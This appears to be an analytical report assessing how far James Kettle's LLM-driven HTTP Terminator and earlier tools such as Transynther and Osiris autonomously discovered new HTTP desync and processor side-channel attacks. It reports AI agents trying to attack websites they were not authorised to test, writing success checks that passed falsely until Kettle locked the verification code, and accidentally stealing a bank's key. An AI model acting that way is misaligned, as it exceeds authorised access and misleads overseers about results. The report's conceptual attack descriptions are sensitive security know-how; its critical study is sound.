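T-Reqs missed some flaws because its design reflected where its designers expected flaws to be. In *The HTTP Garden*, Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier tools concentrated on the servers that forward requests, despite evidence that the most significant faults lie in the servers behind them. They explain that T-Reqs could detect a disagreement only when a forwarding server was at fault. It also generated only single requests, so it could not find smuggling that takes several messages on one connection. Kallus and colleagues found smuggling vulnerabilities that involved no bug in the forwarding server. In *The Silent Danger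 in HTTP*, Mu, Chen and colleagues point out that existing tools concentrated on requests and overlooked faults in how servers handle responses. In each case, the tools missed the flaws because they did not make the comparison that would have exposed them.

*HDiff* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of rules people had to write by drawing rules from the HTTP specifications, which define how a server should treat each kind of message. The researchers still chose to target semantic gap attacks, such as request smuggling, which exploit differences in how two programs interpret the same message. HDiff was therefore looking for more examples of a known kind of attack, and the researchers describe it as "semi-automatic" in the paper's subtitle.

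*SemFuzz* (2026), a more recent tool, uses a language model to extract such rules. In one case, it sent a server a slightly malformed request that should have produced an error message, but the server accepted it. A crash detector would have missed this, whereas the tool caught it by checking the response against a rule from the specification. This showed only that the server broke a rule, so an expert had to confirm that an attacker could use the mistake for request smuggling. Another malformed request crashed the core of the Windows operating system, which was obviously a fault.

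### Medusa and Osiris: processors that leak

Processors are a better place to look for precedents, because two teams there used oracles that were less closely tied to a known fault.

To save time, a modern processor carries out some instructions before it has finished checking whether they are allowed. If the check fails, it discards the results. But the instructions may already have changed what is in the cache, a small, fast memory, and a program can detect the change by timing how long a read takes. The Meltdown attack of 2018 used this to obtain data that a program was not allowed to read. In May 2019 researchers disclosed a related class of attacks that takes data from the processor's internal buffers.

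In *Medusa*, Moghimi, Lipp and colleagues (2020) built a tool called Transynther to search for more attacks of this type. They gave it the building blocks of eight known attacks and the pattern those attacks share, in which an attack prepares the processor, attempts a read that causes a fault, and uses the result before the processor discards it. Transynther combined and altered the blocks at random, and also tried memory settings that no successful attack had used.

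For an oracle, the researchers had a victim program fill the processor's buffers with known values. If the code under test recovered one of those values, it had found a leak, regardless of how the value got out.

Transynther tried about 46,500 pieces of code on three Intel processors in about 26 hours of processor time, and 5,100 of the pieces leaked data. Automatic classification and manual analysis then reduced these to 100 interesting cases. They included a new leak that the team named Medusa, which exposes only data that the processor is collecting to write in bulk. Because Medusa picks up so little unrelated data, the researchers could use it to recover a private encryption key.

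Moghimi and colleagues describe what they found as new variants. Their most general result was a shared cause, which they worked out themselves from the many examples the tool supplied. They concluded that in every known Meltdown-type attack, the failed read passes on whatever data it can reach first. They also had to decide when a leak mattered. On an AMD processor, data remained usable after certain faults in a way that resembled Meltdown, but the researchers judged that this violated no security guarantee.

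Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *Osiris*, wanted a more general search. They say that Medusa's tool did not search for new classes of side channel. A side channel is an unintended route by which a system gives away information, for example through the time an operation takes. They noticed that known timing channels on processors follow three steps. One instruction puts part of the processor into a known state. A second instruction, which may depend on a secret, changes that state. The attacker then times a third instruction to learn whether the state changed.

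Osiris ran each combination of three instructions with and without the middle one and compared the times. A large difference suggested a side channel. The test was not specific to the cache or any other component, so it could catch leaks from parts of the processor that nobody had suspected.

Osiris took its instructions from a public list of 14,039 variants, of which roughly 3,400 would run for an ordinary user on the test machines. On one processor that made about 38.5 billion combinations of three, enough for nearly five days of testing. A search like this has no tendency to repeat published ideas, because it tries every combination. Osiris also measured each candidate many times, checked that the first step reset the processor, and reran the tests in a different random order.

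Over more than 500 hours on five Intel and AMD processors, Osiris rediscovered two known side channels and found four new ones. On one Intel processor it made 68,597 reports, which it sorted into 186 groups and then, by a coarser method, into 16. Duplicates, more than false alarms, made the total so high. Because many instructions read memory, for example, Osiris found 18,799 combinations that were all versions of one known channel. So even when nearly all of an oracle's reports are correct, a discovery can be hard to find among duplicates of what is already known.

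Weber and colleagues then did much of the work by hand. Osiris had shown that a certain type of write instruction pushes data out of the cache, and they tried to use this on memory belonging to the operating system. It did not work directly, but they noticed a side effect that revealed where the system's core was in memory, which operating systems hide from attackers. Their attack worked even on Intel's newest processors, which had resisted most earlier attacks of this kind.

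It is debatable whether any of the four channels is a new class. The best candidate uses an instruction that generates random numbers, because it leaks on both Intel and AMD processors. Weber and colleagues used it to send data between two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud service, which are supposed to be isolated from each other. But they traced the leak to several processor cores competing for one piece of hardware, which is also the root cause of many earlier channels between cores. Other researchers had already built a channel on a closely related instruction. By this report's tests, the channel is therefore a new member of a known class, or at most a new class on a narrow definition.

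Osiris was less general than its test suggests. Weber and colleagues list twelve known timing channels, and Osiris as designed could not find seven of them, mostly because those need more than one instruction in a single step. The team also left out branch instructions, which choose what a program does next, partly because a failed branch could disrupt the test and partly because others had studied branches so thoroughly that the team expected nothing new.

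### Who chose the guarantee?

These tools show that an automated search can find faults nobody has described, which refutes the strongest version of the argument. Osiris found four channels without being given a description of any of them. Transynther's oracle would have registered a planted value however it leaked.

But in all four cases people knew which guarantee to test because earlier researchers had already broken it. Jabiyev and colleagues compared pairs of servers in 2021 because Linhart and colleagues had shown in 2005 that disagreement between servers was dangerous. Somebody could have written a program to compare web servers in 2004, but nobody had a reason to. Weber and colleagues likewise took their three steps from side channels that others had found by hand. The precedents are therefore much better evidence that machines can extend a field than that they can start one.

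This concession may be smaller than it looks, because guarantees are fewer and more general than the ways of breaking them. The single sentence "One visitor's request must not change another visitor's reply" covers every kind of desync, including kinds nobody has imagined. A specialist could write a dozen such sentences for a field and then let the search run unattended, which would satisfy the narrower meaning of working without an expert. The method still depends on fast and reliable tests. Osiris could try more than 200,000 combinations a second on a processor, and few other fields allow such fast testing.

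The precedents answer the objection about interpretation much less well. *Microarchitectural Leakage Templates and Their Application to Cache-Based Side Channels* (2022) describes earlier tools for finding processor leaks as semi-automatic. In Black Hat MEA's *Automated tools to detect microarchitectural attacks*, Moritz Lipp, who worked on Medusa, described automation as complementing manual efforts to find unknown variants. Researchers had to read the 100 cases from Transynther and explain the groups from Osiris, because neither tool could propose a cause in words or compare it with the literature. A language model can at least attempt both, so the older tools don't show whether that part of the work still needs a person.

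## What did James Kettle's HTTP Terminator invent on its own?

In the HTTP Terminator, a language model proposes strange HTTP requests and an oracle checks whether one visitor's request can change another visitor's reply. Kettle built it to test whether such a system could do original research in his own field. By his count, it invented and proved many new ways of triggering a desync, one new desync pattern and one new exploitation technique, all without his help. It also found signs of a new class of vulnerability, which he could not exploit. He does not count Shared-Parser Confusion among these autonomous results.

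### A specialist judging his own field

By 2026 Kettle had published new research at the Black Hat USA conference ten years in a row, according to *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), the project's executive summary from his employer, PortSwigger. Web cache poisoning and several other well-known attacks trace back to his work, as do some of the tools testers use to find them. Outside PortSwigger, SecurityWeek's *New HTTP Request Smuggling Attacks Impacted CDNs, Major Orgs, Millions of Websites* covered the desync attacks he presented in 2025, which affected several large content delivery networks, companies that serve web pages for other sites.

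Kettle wanted to push a fully autonomous system until it failed, because the failures would show where a person still adds something. He also expected critics to say that its discoveries were already known, so he chose a field he knew well.

Kettle is a good judge of whether a technique is new, but he has missed earlier work in his own speciality before. *HTTP/1.1 must die*, which he presented in 2025, described a family of desyncs caused by one obscure header. While finishing that work, he realised that a write-up from the previous year had already described one of them. In the results below, "new" therefore means new to Kettle.

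His employer also has money at stake. PortSwigger sells Burp Suite, a set of tools for people who test websites. In May 2026, three months before Kettle presented the research, PortSwigger paid for an interview about it, and Risky Bulletin's *James Kettle built an AI hacker* (2026) told listeners it would cover how the company planned to build the research into Burp Suite. Hughes's *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (2026), on PortSwigger's blog, connected the project to Burp AT, the company's AI testing product, and drew the lesson that an AI system does much better with purpose-built security tools and an expert's judgement at the right moments.

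That conclusion suits PortSwigger, which sells such tools to such experts and would benefit from both an inventive AI and an indispensable expert. The conclusion could still be right. Kettle has published the source code, and he says that the HTTP Terminator itself is unsuitable for a commercial product and is not part of Burp AT. Given the company's interest, though, it is worth checking what the AI and the expert each contributed to each result.

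### Four kinds of novelty

Kettle explains what would count as new in his field mainly through examples. The descriptions in the middle column are interpretations of those examples.

| Kind | What is new | One of Kettle's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One oddity in a request that makes two servers disagree | A header with which the sender asks permission before sending the rest of the request |
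| Pattern | A form of disagreement that many triggers can produce | The front-end sees a header that the back-end overlooks |
| Class | The pair of rules by which the two servers work out where a request ends | The front-end assumes the request has no body, and the back-end uses the declared length |
| Exploitation technique | A way to turn a desync into harm | Making a website send one visitor's replies to another |

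A class in this sense is quite narrow. In his 2025 paper, Kettle listed four rules by which a server may work out a message's length, and he names most classes after the pair of rules in conflict. Four rules allow at most twelve pairs in which the front-end and back-end use different rules. Kettle also wrote that all the attacks in that paper had the same root cause, which is that HTTP/1.1 separates requests so poorly that tiny bugs become serious. By the tests this report uses, a new pair of rules would normally count as a new member of the class that Linhart and colleagues described in 2005.

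However, Kettle's standard of proof is high, because a technique must work on somebody else's live website. This rules out ideas that look original but fail in any realistic arrangement of servers. Kettle says an AI system can easily produce such ideas from a server's source code.

### From plain requests to 15,000 fragments

The system follows the four stages of Kettle's own research. It proposes ideas, tests them, turns the ones that work into real attacks, and uses each discovery as a starting point for more. Kettle calls the last stage the discovery cascade.

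Kettle began by asking a model for novel requests that might expose faults in web servers. He left the usual names for his field out of the instructions, hoping for more original answers. The first candidate contained two different values for its own length. The field's 2005 founding paper opened with this trick, and it is the first worked example in MITRE's catalogue entry. Many other candidates looked to him as if the model had copied them from his own publications, and few would have worked.

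Researchers in this field have long read technical specifications for inspiration, because these documents are full of exceptions and half-forgotten features that programmers had to implement somehow. Kettle automated this practice by giving his system 138 specifications, covering HTTP and the protocol that carries email, which it split into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. The model had to propose one to five requests based on each fragment. After the system removed duplicates, 30,000 candidate requests remained, an average of two per fragment.

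The fragments are short because models stick closely to whatever background they get, as Kettle had seen when he tested whether they could reinvent one of his unpublished techniques. A long document would have made all the answers similar, whereas two sentences give a model little to copy. The variety of the candidates therefore came mostly from the specifications. The model had to work out how a server might mishandle the feature it was given, and repeat this 15,000 times.

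One fragment dealt with a shortcut in encrypted connections that lets a browser send data early. The model responded with a request that used an obscure header from this shortcut but left out the other parts that should go with it. This caused a desync on one website, which seemed to have an unusual setup with a Microsoft product behind Akamai's network. Kettle's rule is that a significant trigger should work on several different servers, so this one counted as a curiosity.

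Kettle had also planned to feed the system other sources, such as mailing lists and public bug reports, so it could try to exploit a newly reported fault immediately. He never did this, because the specifications alone gave him more findings than he needed.

PentesterLab (2026), commenting as a practitioner, called the HTTP results good but considered the method the bigger lesson. That seems right, and the method was Kettle's. The same models produced almost nothing new when he asked them directly, but a great deal when he split their reading into smaller parts.

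### An oracle for contaminated replies

To test a candidate, the system first sends an ordinary request that always gets the same reply. It then sends the candidate over a separate connection and repeats the ordinary request. If the reply changes, the candidate has probably interfered with the ordinary request behind the front-end, where the two share a connection.

```
Connection 1:  ordinary request   ->  usual reply
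Connection 2:  candidate request
Connection 1:  ordinary request   ->  different reply?  Flag the candidate.
```

The separate connection rules out the common error of mistaking normal replies to back-to-back requests for a desync. It also lets the ordinary request represent a visit from another user, who should never be affected by what someone else has sent.

The oracle does not specify what the altered reply should look like, so it can detect kinds of desync that Kettle has never heard of. A follow-up test combines the candidate with standard forms of attack and looks for a third, distinct reply. If one of the attacks produces such a reply, the system can assign the desync to a known class.

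Kettle ran the tests day and night from one rented server against 30,000 websites. All of them belonged to organisations that authorise outsiders to look for vulnerabilities, either for a bounty or under a published disclosure policy. To avoid overloading the sites, he limited the system to less than one request per second on each.

That limit makes the search very slow for automated testing. Each trial needs at least two requests, the candidate and the ordinary one, so trying all 30,000 candidates once on one website would take more than 16 hours. The system also varies the candidates at random and eventually pairs them, because some triggers work only in combination. Kettle says it would try over a billion different triggers on each website if it ran for long enough, which would take more than 60 years at that speed.

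Osiris tested processors so quickly that it didn't need well-chosen candidates. Blind enumeration is hopeless on live websites, so a model that suggests plausible candidates is much more useful there.

The system confirmed roughly 700 vulnerable targets, a little over 2% of the websites it tested. That count is a poor measure of how many different flaws it found, because many websites run the same server software. Kettle previewed more than a dozen of the more original triggers. He gives no total for the triggers that worked, so readers can't calculate from his paper what share of the 30,000 ideas succeeded.

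HDHunter, an automated tool built by Mu and colleagues, has also found new desync vulnerabilities. It compares how different programs read the same HTTP message, and it found 17 new vulnerabilities in 19 well-known products. Nine of them received CVE numbers. These figures aren't directly comparable with Kettle's, because HDHunter tests individual programs in a laboratory, while Kettle tested whole websites without access to their software. But HDHunter's results make it harder to treat new desync flaws as proof of a language model's creativity. The specific triggers in some of Kettle's findings are better evidence.

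### The label that belonged on responses

When a browser asks for several separate pieces of a file, the server can send them in one response, labeled "multipart/byteranges", with a marker between the pieces. The label makes sense only on a response, because a browser's request does not contain pieces of a file.

One of the 15,000 fragments was a sentence from an old HTTP specification that mentioned this label as an exception to a rule. The model proposed putting the label on a request. Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to the sentence, partly because it concerned responses and partly because he had never seen the header that carries the label cause a desync.

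The model also suggested making the rest of the request imitate a real set of file pieces, with markers, and putting the hidden part of the attack after the last marker. Kettle thought this made a lot of sense and would have counted it as a new pattern if it had worked, but it did not work on any website.

The working version combined the label alone with a standard form of attack in which the front-end uses a request's declared length and the back-end assumes the request has no body. This combination affected more than 200 websites, including an American bank's, and several unrelated server products. No other trigger compromised as many systems. The working version presumably arose in the testing stage, which routinely combined new triggers with standard forms of attack.

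The model chose the right place to look but wrongly predicted what it would find there. A specialist reading the proposal would have had two good reasons to reject it, the unpromising header and the faulty layout. The system tested it anyway because testing it took almost no effort. This looks more like productive guessing than understanding, but a leading expert had not made that guess in four years of work on the subject. Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that the system came up with desync methods Kettle had not thought of. The interview's conclusion was that AI can do new security research, though nobody should expect it from a single instruction.

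Another trigger came from a warning in a current HTTP specification that servers should treat a request as faulty if it combines an old version of the protocol with a newer way of marking the request's length. Anyone in the field would think of testing that combination with the usual setting. The model also suggested a rarer setting, which caused desyncs on quite a few websites, including a US government site.

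The system came up with the trigger and confirmed the fault, but it could not yet exploit a desync. Kettle passed the trigger to Paolo Arnolfo, a bounty hunter he had worked with before, who used it to get into several sites. On an airport's site, it exposed staff pages with flight, passenger and luggage details. The cause turned out to be a fault in F5's Big-IP product.

### Agents that made beginners' mistakes

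Kettle then set out to automate that last step. He picked response queue poisoning, which researchers had studied less than easier attacks and which seemed more likely to produce something new. It depends on making the back-end send one more reply than the front-end expects.

```
Front-end expects:  reply to A | reply to B  | reply to C
Back-end sends:     reply to A | extra reply | reply to B | reply to C
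```

The front-end hands out replies in the order they arrive, so visitor B gets the extra reply and visitor C gets the one meant for B. If C is the attacker, he may now have B's login credentials.

Kettle gave AI agents control of Turbo Intruder, the program he uses to do this work manually, and had them attack every vulnerable target. He describes the models' understanding of desync exploitation as "terrible". The agents mistook normal replies for a desync. They also treated connection reuse as a requirement of the attack, and gave up when they could not reuse a connection. They misunderstood the attack's name too, and some reported success after altering a visitor's reply, when the goal was to receive it.

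Kettle also changed how he presented the tools to the agents. At times, some agents tried to attack websites they had no authority to test, which is a good reason to supervise such a system whatever it can discover.

A different problem arose when the agents had to prove their results. Each one wrote a program to carry out the attack and described how to recognise the victim's reply. Some of these descriptions also matched the attacker's own reply, so the check passed although nobody had stolen anything. It is unclear from Kettle's account whether the agents did this on purpose, but it would make no difference to a researcher reading the reports.

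He solved this by having ordinary code, instead of the model, decide whether the attack had worked. He split the attack program in two and locked the part that made this decision, so the agents could not change it. Whenever an agent found a way around the check, he added code to block it. He also divided the work into steps and started each one with a fresh agent, which received only the evidence and programs from the step before. That kept one agent's bad reasoning from misleading the next. He says the final version produced no false positives.

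That figure covers only the successes that the system reported. Kettle does not say how many vulnerable websites the agents failed to exploit.

Kettle had thought of automation as AI against human, but the experience led him to recommend dividing the work between AI, code and human. A researcher can start by letting a model do everything, then move one job after another to fixed code, which is faster and can be improved step by step. That code contains the researcher's knowledge. For example, the HTTP Terminator can reject a false success because Kettle knew what a real one looks like.

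Once the fixed code was in place, the system could turn an idea into a working attack. Under one specification, certain requests turn a connection into a tunnel, and the usual statements of length then no longer apply. From that sentence in the specification, the HTTP Terminator produced a trigger and carried out response queue poisoning on a live website running a product from BeyondTrust, a security company. Many BeyondTrust products contained the flaw, but an attacker could exploit it only where the front-end passed such requests on. Kettle says the system was lucky to find such a site.

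PortSwigger's executive summary makes the system's contribution look slightly larger than the full paper does. The summary describes the system as "autonomously proving real-world impact", then lists BeyondTrust, Apache Traffic Server and Citrix NetScaler as the flawed products behind the breaches. But according to the full paper, the bank in the Citrix case blamed a misconfiguration of its own server. Kettle also writes that he took part in every step of the chain that led to the Apache flaw.

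### One idea in sixteen

Response queue poisoning often fails because of timing. If the extra reply arrives right behind the expected one, the front-end may detect the excess data and close the connection, leaving the attacker with nothing. The only known remedy was to send enormous numbers of requests very quickly, which often fails too and can knock a website offline. In 2025, Kettle and his collaborators sent 27,000 requests to a quiet GitLab site before they received a single reply meant for somebody else.

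Several remedies looked possible in theory. For instance, a request that takes the back-end longer to process should delay the extra reply. Testing each remedy by hand would have been slow and fiddly, so Kettle had an agent propose sixteen ideas and built a system to try all of them on every target. Some changed when or how the attacker sent the requests, and others relied on unusually slow, fast, large or small replies.

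One of the sixteen survived. Kettle calls it the dangling-byte technique because the attacker leaves the hidden request one byte short. The back-end cannot answer an incomplete request, so it waits until the next visitor's request supplies the missing byte, then sends the extra reply. The front-end is now expecting a reply, so it accepts this one as normal. This removes the timing problem completely, but the technique works only on back-ends that accept any type of request.

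This is probably the strongest of Kettle's claims for autonomous invention. He supplied the problem, several hundred vulnerable websites and a reliable way to measure success, and an agent came up with the solution. Unlike the byteranges trigger, the idea worked as the agent proposed it and for the intended reason. Its main ingredient, making a back-end wait for missing data, was already part of Kettle's 2019 test for desync, but as far as he knows, nobody had used such a delay to solve this problem in the seven years since.

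The score of one in sixteen may be too low. Kettle was surprised that the other fifteen ideas all failed, but he moved on to another experiment before investigating why. A fault in the tests could have made some good ideas fail, as had already happened elsewhere in the system.

### A new pattern, hidden by a bug

The only new pattern Kettle credits to the system is a request that includes the same length twice. Some servers treat this request as if it had no body, even though the two lengths don't conflict.

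Kettle came across it while studying how servers reply. He had changed the part of the system that flags unusual responses so that it would report any unambiguous request that received two replies. It immediately flagged a server at Meta. The request was actually ambiguous, because it stated two different lengths, but a bug had let it through. When Kettle examined the server by hand, he found that it ignored the lengths even when they were identical and correct. He mentioned this to Arnolfo and another bounty hunter, Francesco Mariani, who scanned for the same behaviour and broke into an organisation's central login server.

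Kettle's own system had not found that server first because another bug had been corrupting every request with two matching lengths before the system sent it. When he fixed the bug, many triggers that the model had invented months earlier began to work. One morning he found that the system had used one of them against most of a bank's public websites. While building its proof overnight, it had also accidentally stolen a long-lived key to the bank's systems.

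Kettle's claim holds to the extent that the model invented these triggers and the system eventually proved them unattended. But the triggers were among 30,000 others, and the system did not identify them as examples of one general mistake. Kettle found that pattern manually, and two other people had exploited it before the system was able to test it. Of the three kinds of result he calls autonomous, this one depended most on people.

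### Which results reach the level of a class?

None of the results that the system both invented and proved is a new class by this report's definition. The dangling-byte technique exploits desyncs that already exist. Sending two length headers with the same value is a new way to trigger a desync, but it is fairly similar to an old one. MITRE's entry on smuggling already names duplicate length headers as a source of disagreement, without requiring that the numbers differ.

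The byteranges trigger comes closer to being a new class, because it works on unrelated products that seem to share a mistake. But it produces a familiar kind of desync, in which the back-end ignores the body of a request. If there is a new class here, it lies in the reason servers act on a label meant for responses when it appears on a request. That question led to Shared-Parser Confusion.

Response forking is the only desync result that Kettle presents as a possible new class. It began with a reply that ended in unreadable data, which Kettle found was a complete second reply, compressed and without its headers. The website had answered one request twice. This didn't require two servers to disagree about a length, and the request didn't even need a body. In theory the extra reply could still poison the queue, but it didn't on that website, and Kettle has not found another where it does.

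Kettle lists response forking among the things the system found evidence of, though he was closely involved. The oracle for contaminated replies did not catch it. Kettle had noticed that the system was making servers leak data from memory but not flagging it, so he had added a check for replies that mixed text with unreadable data. That check flagged the strange reply, and he worked out what it was.

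Response forking could have a better claim to be a class than most of what Kettle calls classes, if it turns up elsewhere. MITRE defines smuggling as two programs interpreting a message inconsistently. In response forking, a server interprets the message the same way as the neighbouring program but answers it twice, which is arguably a different flaw. So far, Kettle has described it on only one website, where he could not turn it into an attack.

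## Who discovered Shared-Parser Confusion, the model or the specialist?

Shared-Parser Confusion is Kettle's name for faults that arise when a server reads requests with code and rules meant for responses. A language model stated the idea, and Kettle recognized that it mattered. The idea came from the discovery cascade, the last stage of his system and the one where he thinks a human researcher adds the most.

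### Using one finding to reach the next

Kettle pictures all possible techniques, known and unknown, as a tree. A discovery sits at the end of a branch, and a researcher who works back towards the trunk may find other branches that nobody has explored. For every finding, he asks how he can detect similar behaviour elsewhere and whether its cause makes other attacks possible. The answers may lead to another finding, and he then asks the same questions about that one.

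Kettle had worked this way for years without thinking much about it. He realised how much depended on it only when the HTTP Terminator logged every step that led to each discovery. He argues that the best source of ideas is something nobody else knows. Anyone can give a model the HTTP specifications, but only the person who made an unpublished finding can build on it.

### From a harness bug to a flaw in Apache Traffic Server

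The longest chain Kettle describes depended on several accidents and two changes that he made to the system.

```
Luck:    a bug in the harness garbles a request
Luck:    a leaking server also varies its status code, so the oracle reacts
Kettle:  adds a check for text mixed with unreadable data
             -> finds response forking
Kettle:  adds checks for doubled pages and stray headers
Luck:    an off-topic candidate meets a helpful random change
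             -> finds a zero-day in Apache Traffic Server
```

The discovery began when the model generated a request with an incomplete opening line, which a bug in the harness garbled further. On an investment website, the garbled request made the server include pieces of its own memory in the reply. Such a leak is dangerous because the memory may hold other people's data, but it isn't a desync, and the system checked only for desyncs. The system flagged this server because the site also happened to vary its status code, the number that indicates whether a request succeeded. The oracle treated that variation as a sign that one request had changed the reply to another.

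Strictly speaking, this was a false alarm. A system that reported only repeatable results might well have discarded it.

This alarm led Kettle to add the check for replies that mix text with unreadable data, which exposed more memory leaks and then response forking. He wanted an exploitable example of response forking, so he added checks for two likely signs of an extra reply: a page that begins twice, and headers in the middle of a page.

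A different finding began with one of the 15,000 fragments, which explained when a cache should discard its stored copy of a page. The model was supposed to propose desync triggers, but this fragment led it to write a muddled version of another attack, which uses a cache to make a page unavailable. The system tested every candidate repeatedly, and at some point it randomly changed this one and combined it with a standard test that instructs a server to repeat what it has received. One server then put the headers of the next request inside a reply, and Kettle's new check flagged the reply.

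The server was running Apache Traffic Server, an open-source program that stores and forwards web traffic. The flaw was a zero-day, and the program's developers have since patched it as CVE-2026-63078. Kettle attributes the discovery to a badly behaved model, a lucky alteration, the right test and the updated checks.

Kettle's flaw is interesting mainly for how he reached it, since it was a new instance of a known class in a program with many other flaws. Apache Traffic Server's *July 2026 CVE Release* (2026) lists 34 vulnerabilities, including request smuggling, which the project learned of through its normal security process and an independent audit. One advisory on Openwall (2026) describes smuggling through headers that the server should have removed.

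The specialist doesn't call this cascade autonomous, because he analysed a finding and oversaw a change to the code at every step. He thinks a better design might have managed without him. The signs of a suspicious reply were written into the program. A system that stored them as data could perhaps add new ones itself, if it also dealt with the extra noise. That would be hard, because each new sign makes the oracle looser. A person who adds two or three signs can inspect the extra results, but a system that added hundreds would need some way to tell which signs were worth keeping.

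Another chain began when a vendor, BeyondTrust, asked Kettle how to reproduce the flaw in its product by sending a request directly to the server, without a front-end. An attacker would gain nothing from such a test, but while designing it Kettle realised that he could use it to look for flaws elsewhere. A tester learns little when a server sends two replies to an ambiguous request. But if the server sends two replies to a request that obeys the standard and can only be read as one, other servers, including a front-end, will probably still read it as one. Kettle had the system flag such cases, and this led to the server at Meta that ignored a request's length when the request stated it twice.

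Both chains went through findings that were nearly useless on their own. An automated system that kept only results with proven harm would have discarded those findings and missed the later discoveries.

### Automating the cascade

Kettle next tried to have a model do this work. For each finding, he gave it the evidence and the fragment of specification behind the request. He asked it to suggest one to three explanations for what the server had done, and to consider whether any of them had consequences beyond desync. This copied his own method of forming a theory about a finding and then seeing what else the theory would allow.

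The model made small connections that Kettle found valuable, but it struggled to make the larger jumps he could see, even when he pushed it hard. Urging it to think bigger helped a little. He gives no examples of the jumps it missed, so it's difficult to judge how obvious they were.

The system loaded new desync triggers from the model's answers straight into the testing stage. This completed a loop in which the system found something, explained it, generated a related request and tested that too, all without human involvement. The loop worked but produced only a few small findings. Kettle suspects that the original 30,000 candidates had already covered most of what the model could suggest, and that the loop would matter more in a field where ideas are harder to come by.

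Kettle read the ideas for attacks other than desync. He had included them as an afterthought, but they turned out to be the more valuable output. He reports three, including Shared-Parser Confusion.

The comparison is unfair because the automatic half was searching an area that the system had already covered thoroughly, while the half that Kettle read could explore anything. It therefore doesn't show that the loop needed a human reader to produce anything important. An automatic loop that could test ideas outside desync might have done better, but Kettle didn't build one.

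### Status-line injection and range cache poisoning

The first line of an HTTP request ends with the protocol's name and version, and the first line of the reply, called the status line, begins with them. Some servers copy this text from the request into the reply without checking it. This lets the sender write whatever they like at the start of the reply, which Kettle calls status-line injection.

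This doesn't harm anyone directly. But the front-end has to read the reply before passing it on, so the sender can get strange text into code that normally handles only what the back-end writes. At one bank, this caused what Kettle describes as a complete breakdown in how the server buffered its data. He has not turned it into an attack on another user, and he invites others to try.

Range cache poisoning exploits the feature that lets a browser request part of a file. A server is supposed to give a partial reply its own status code, but the model found that some servers used the code for a complete reply. A cache that relied on this code could store the part and serve it to later visitors as the whole file.

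An attacker who chose the part carefully might then control what those visitors saw. Some front-ends might join several pieces in an order the attacker chose. Others might serve a slice that starts partway through a page, so text the website had made safe would no longer be safe without the content around it. Kettle presents this as a possibility and names no website where it works.

By the standard he applies to desync ideas, both are research leads. But they show that the model could notice something odd in a server's reply and work out why an attacker might care, which is more than a detector for crashes or contaminated replies can do.

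### A rule for responses, applied to requests

HTTP requests and responses have almost the same layout, with an opening line, then headers, and sometimes a body. They differ mainly in the opening line and the rules for finding where the body ends. A programmer has good reason to write one parser, the code that splits a message into its parts, for both. Problems arise when a request contains something that belongs only in a response and the parser treats it as it would in a response.

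For example, the 1999 specification of HTTP/1.1 let the markers between the pieces of a "multipart/byteranges" response determine where the response ended. The label has no such role in a request, where the declared length should determine the end. A server that applies the response rule to a request anyway can place the request's end at a different point than its neighbour does.

```
Response with the label  ->  shared parser  ->  response rule, correctly applied
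Request with the label   ->  shared parser  ->  response rule, wrongly applied

-> servers disagree about the end
```

The model reached this explanation while analysing one of the many websites where the label had worked. It wrote that the rule was meant for responses, and that a parser using the same code for requests and responses would misapply it to requests. Sometimes it went further, writing that "any response-processing feature could be exploited by a request".

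Kettle's system gave the model part of the explanation. Along with the evidence, it supplied the fragment behind the trigger, which was explicitly about responses. The model had to add that programmers often share code between requests and responses. That is a sensible inference, but hardly a remarkable one for a system trained on a great deal of source code.

The further step is more impressive because it goes from one label to every feature of a response and gives other researchers a list of places to look. Linhart and colleagues similarly generalized from two Sun products to HTTP devices.

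The model made this step only intermittently, and Kettle doesn't say how often. The system had about 700 vulnerable targets, more than 200 of them vulnerable through the byteranges label. If it ran the analysis once per target and gave one to three explanations each time, it produced 700 to 2,100 explanations, of which 200 to 600 concerned the label. By this rough estimate, the model had at least 200 chances to make the general point.

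The idea of Shared-Parser Confusion came up more than once in the model's attempts, which suggests that the model could reach it with some regularity when it had the right evidence. If it had come up only once in so many attempts, it could have been luck, and the person who picked it out would deserve most of the credit. A program can also pick out a recurring idea more easily than one that appears once among thousands.

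Kettle saw at once that the idea applied widely. He had previously noticed servers acting on a header called Set-Cookie when it arrived in a request, and had not understood why. Websites use that header in responses to store small pieces of data in a visitor's browser, so a server has no reason to obey it in a request. Shared-Parser Confusion explained this behaviour. That made the idea more likely to be right, because it had not been designed to explain the behaviour, and only someone with Kettle's experience could have supplied the observation.

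### Orange Tsai's earlier work on Apache

Kettle then searched for earlier publications of the idea. The closest match he found was *Confusion Attacks*, in which the security researcher Orange Tsai (2024) examined architectural problems in Apache HTTP Server, a separate program from Apache Traffic Server.

The overlap concerns small programs that a web server runs to produce pages. If such a program returns a redirect to another page on the same site, Apache can follow the redirect itself instead of telling the browser to. GBHackers, a security news site, reports that an attacker could use this behaviour to control the header that gives the content type, and so influence what Apache did next.

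In that attack, a header on a reply affects how the server continues to process a request. Shared-Parser Confusion works in the opposite direction, with a request containing a feature that belongs on a reply. In both cases, the server acts on the header or feature because it doesn't keep requests and replies separate.

Kettle calls the overlap partial. He says Tsai focused so heavily on Apache that he did not generalise the idea into a class that works on unrelated servers. The distinction seems reasonable, though Kettle has an interest in drawing it. It also means the claim to novelty rests almost entirely on the generalisation. If Shared-Parser Confusion turns out to affect only a few features, Tsai's work will look like a closer precedent.

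Tsai published two years before Kettle, so the model may have learned from his paper during training. That would not count as expert help, but it would make the idea a little less original.

### Who did what

The table applies the five points at which human skill can enter to Shared-Parser Confusion alone.

| Point | The model and the automated tests | Kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the field | Nothing | Chose desync, and chose specifications as the source of ideas |
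| Building the harness | Probably some of the programming | Designed the tests, and based the analysis step on his own method |
| Steering the run | Proposed the byteranges label | Added the analysis step during the project and pressed the model for bigger ideas |
| Interpreting results | Explained why the label worked, and sometimes stated the general idea | Recognised its importance, connected it with Set-Cookie and searched for earlier work |
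| Proving them | Showed that the label caused desyncs on more than 200 websites | Says he validated the wider idea, but describes no separate tests of it |

The entry on programming is a guess from Kettle's remark that he oversaw code changes.

The table suggests that Kettle understates the human role. According to PortSwigger's summary, the system's power comes from putting a researcher back in "at exactly one point", the discovery cascade. That may well be the best place for a researcher once such a system exists, but in this case Kettle contributed at all five points.

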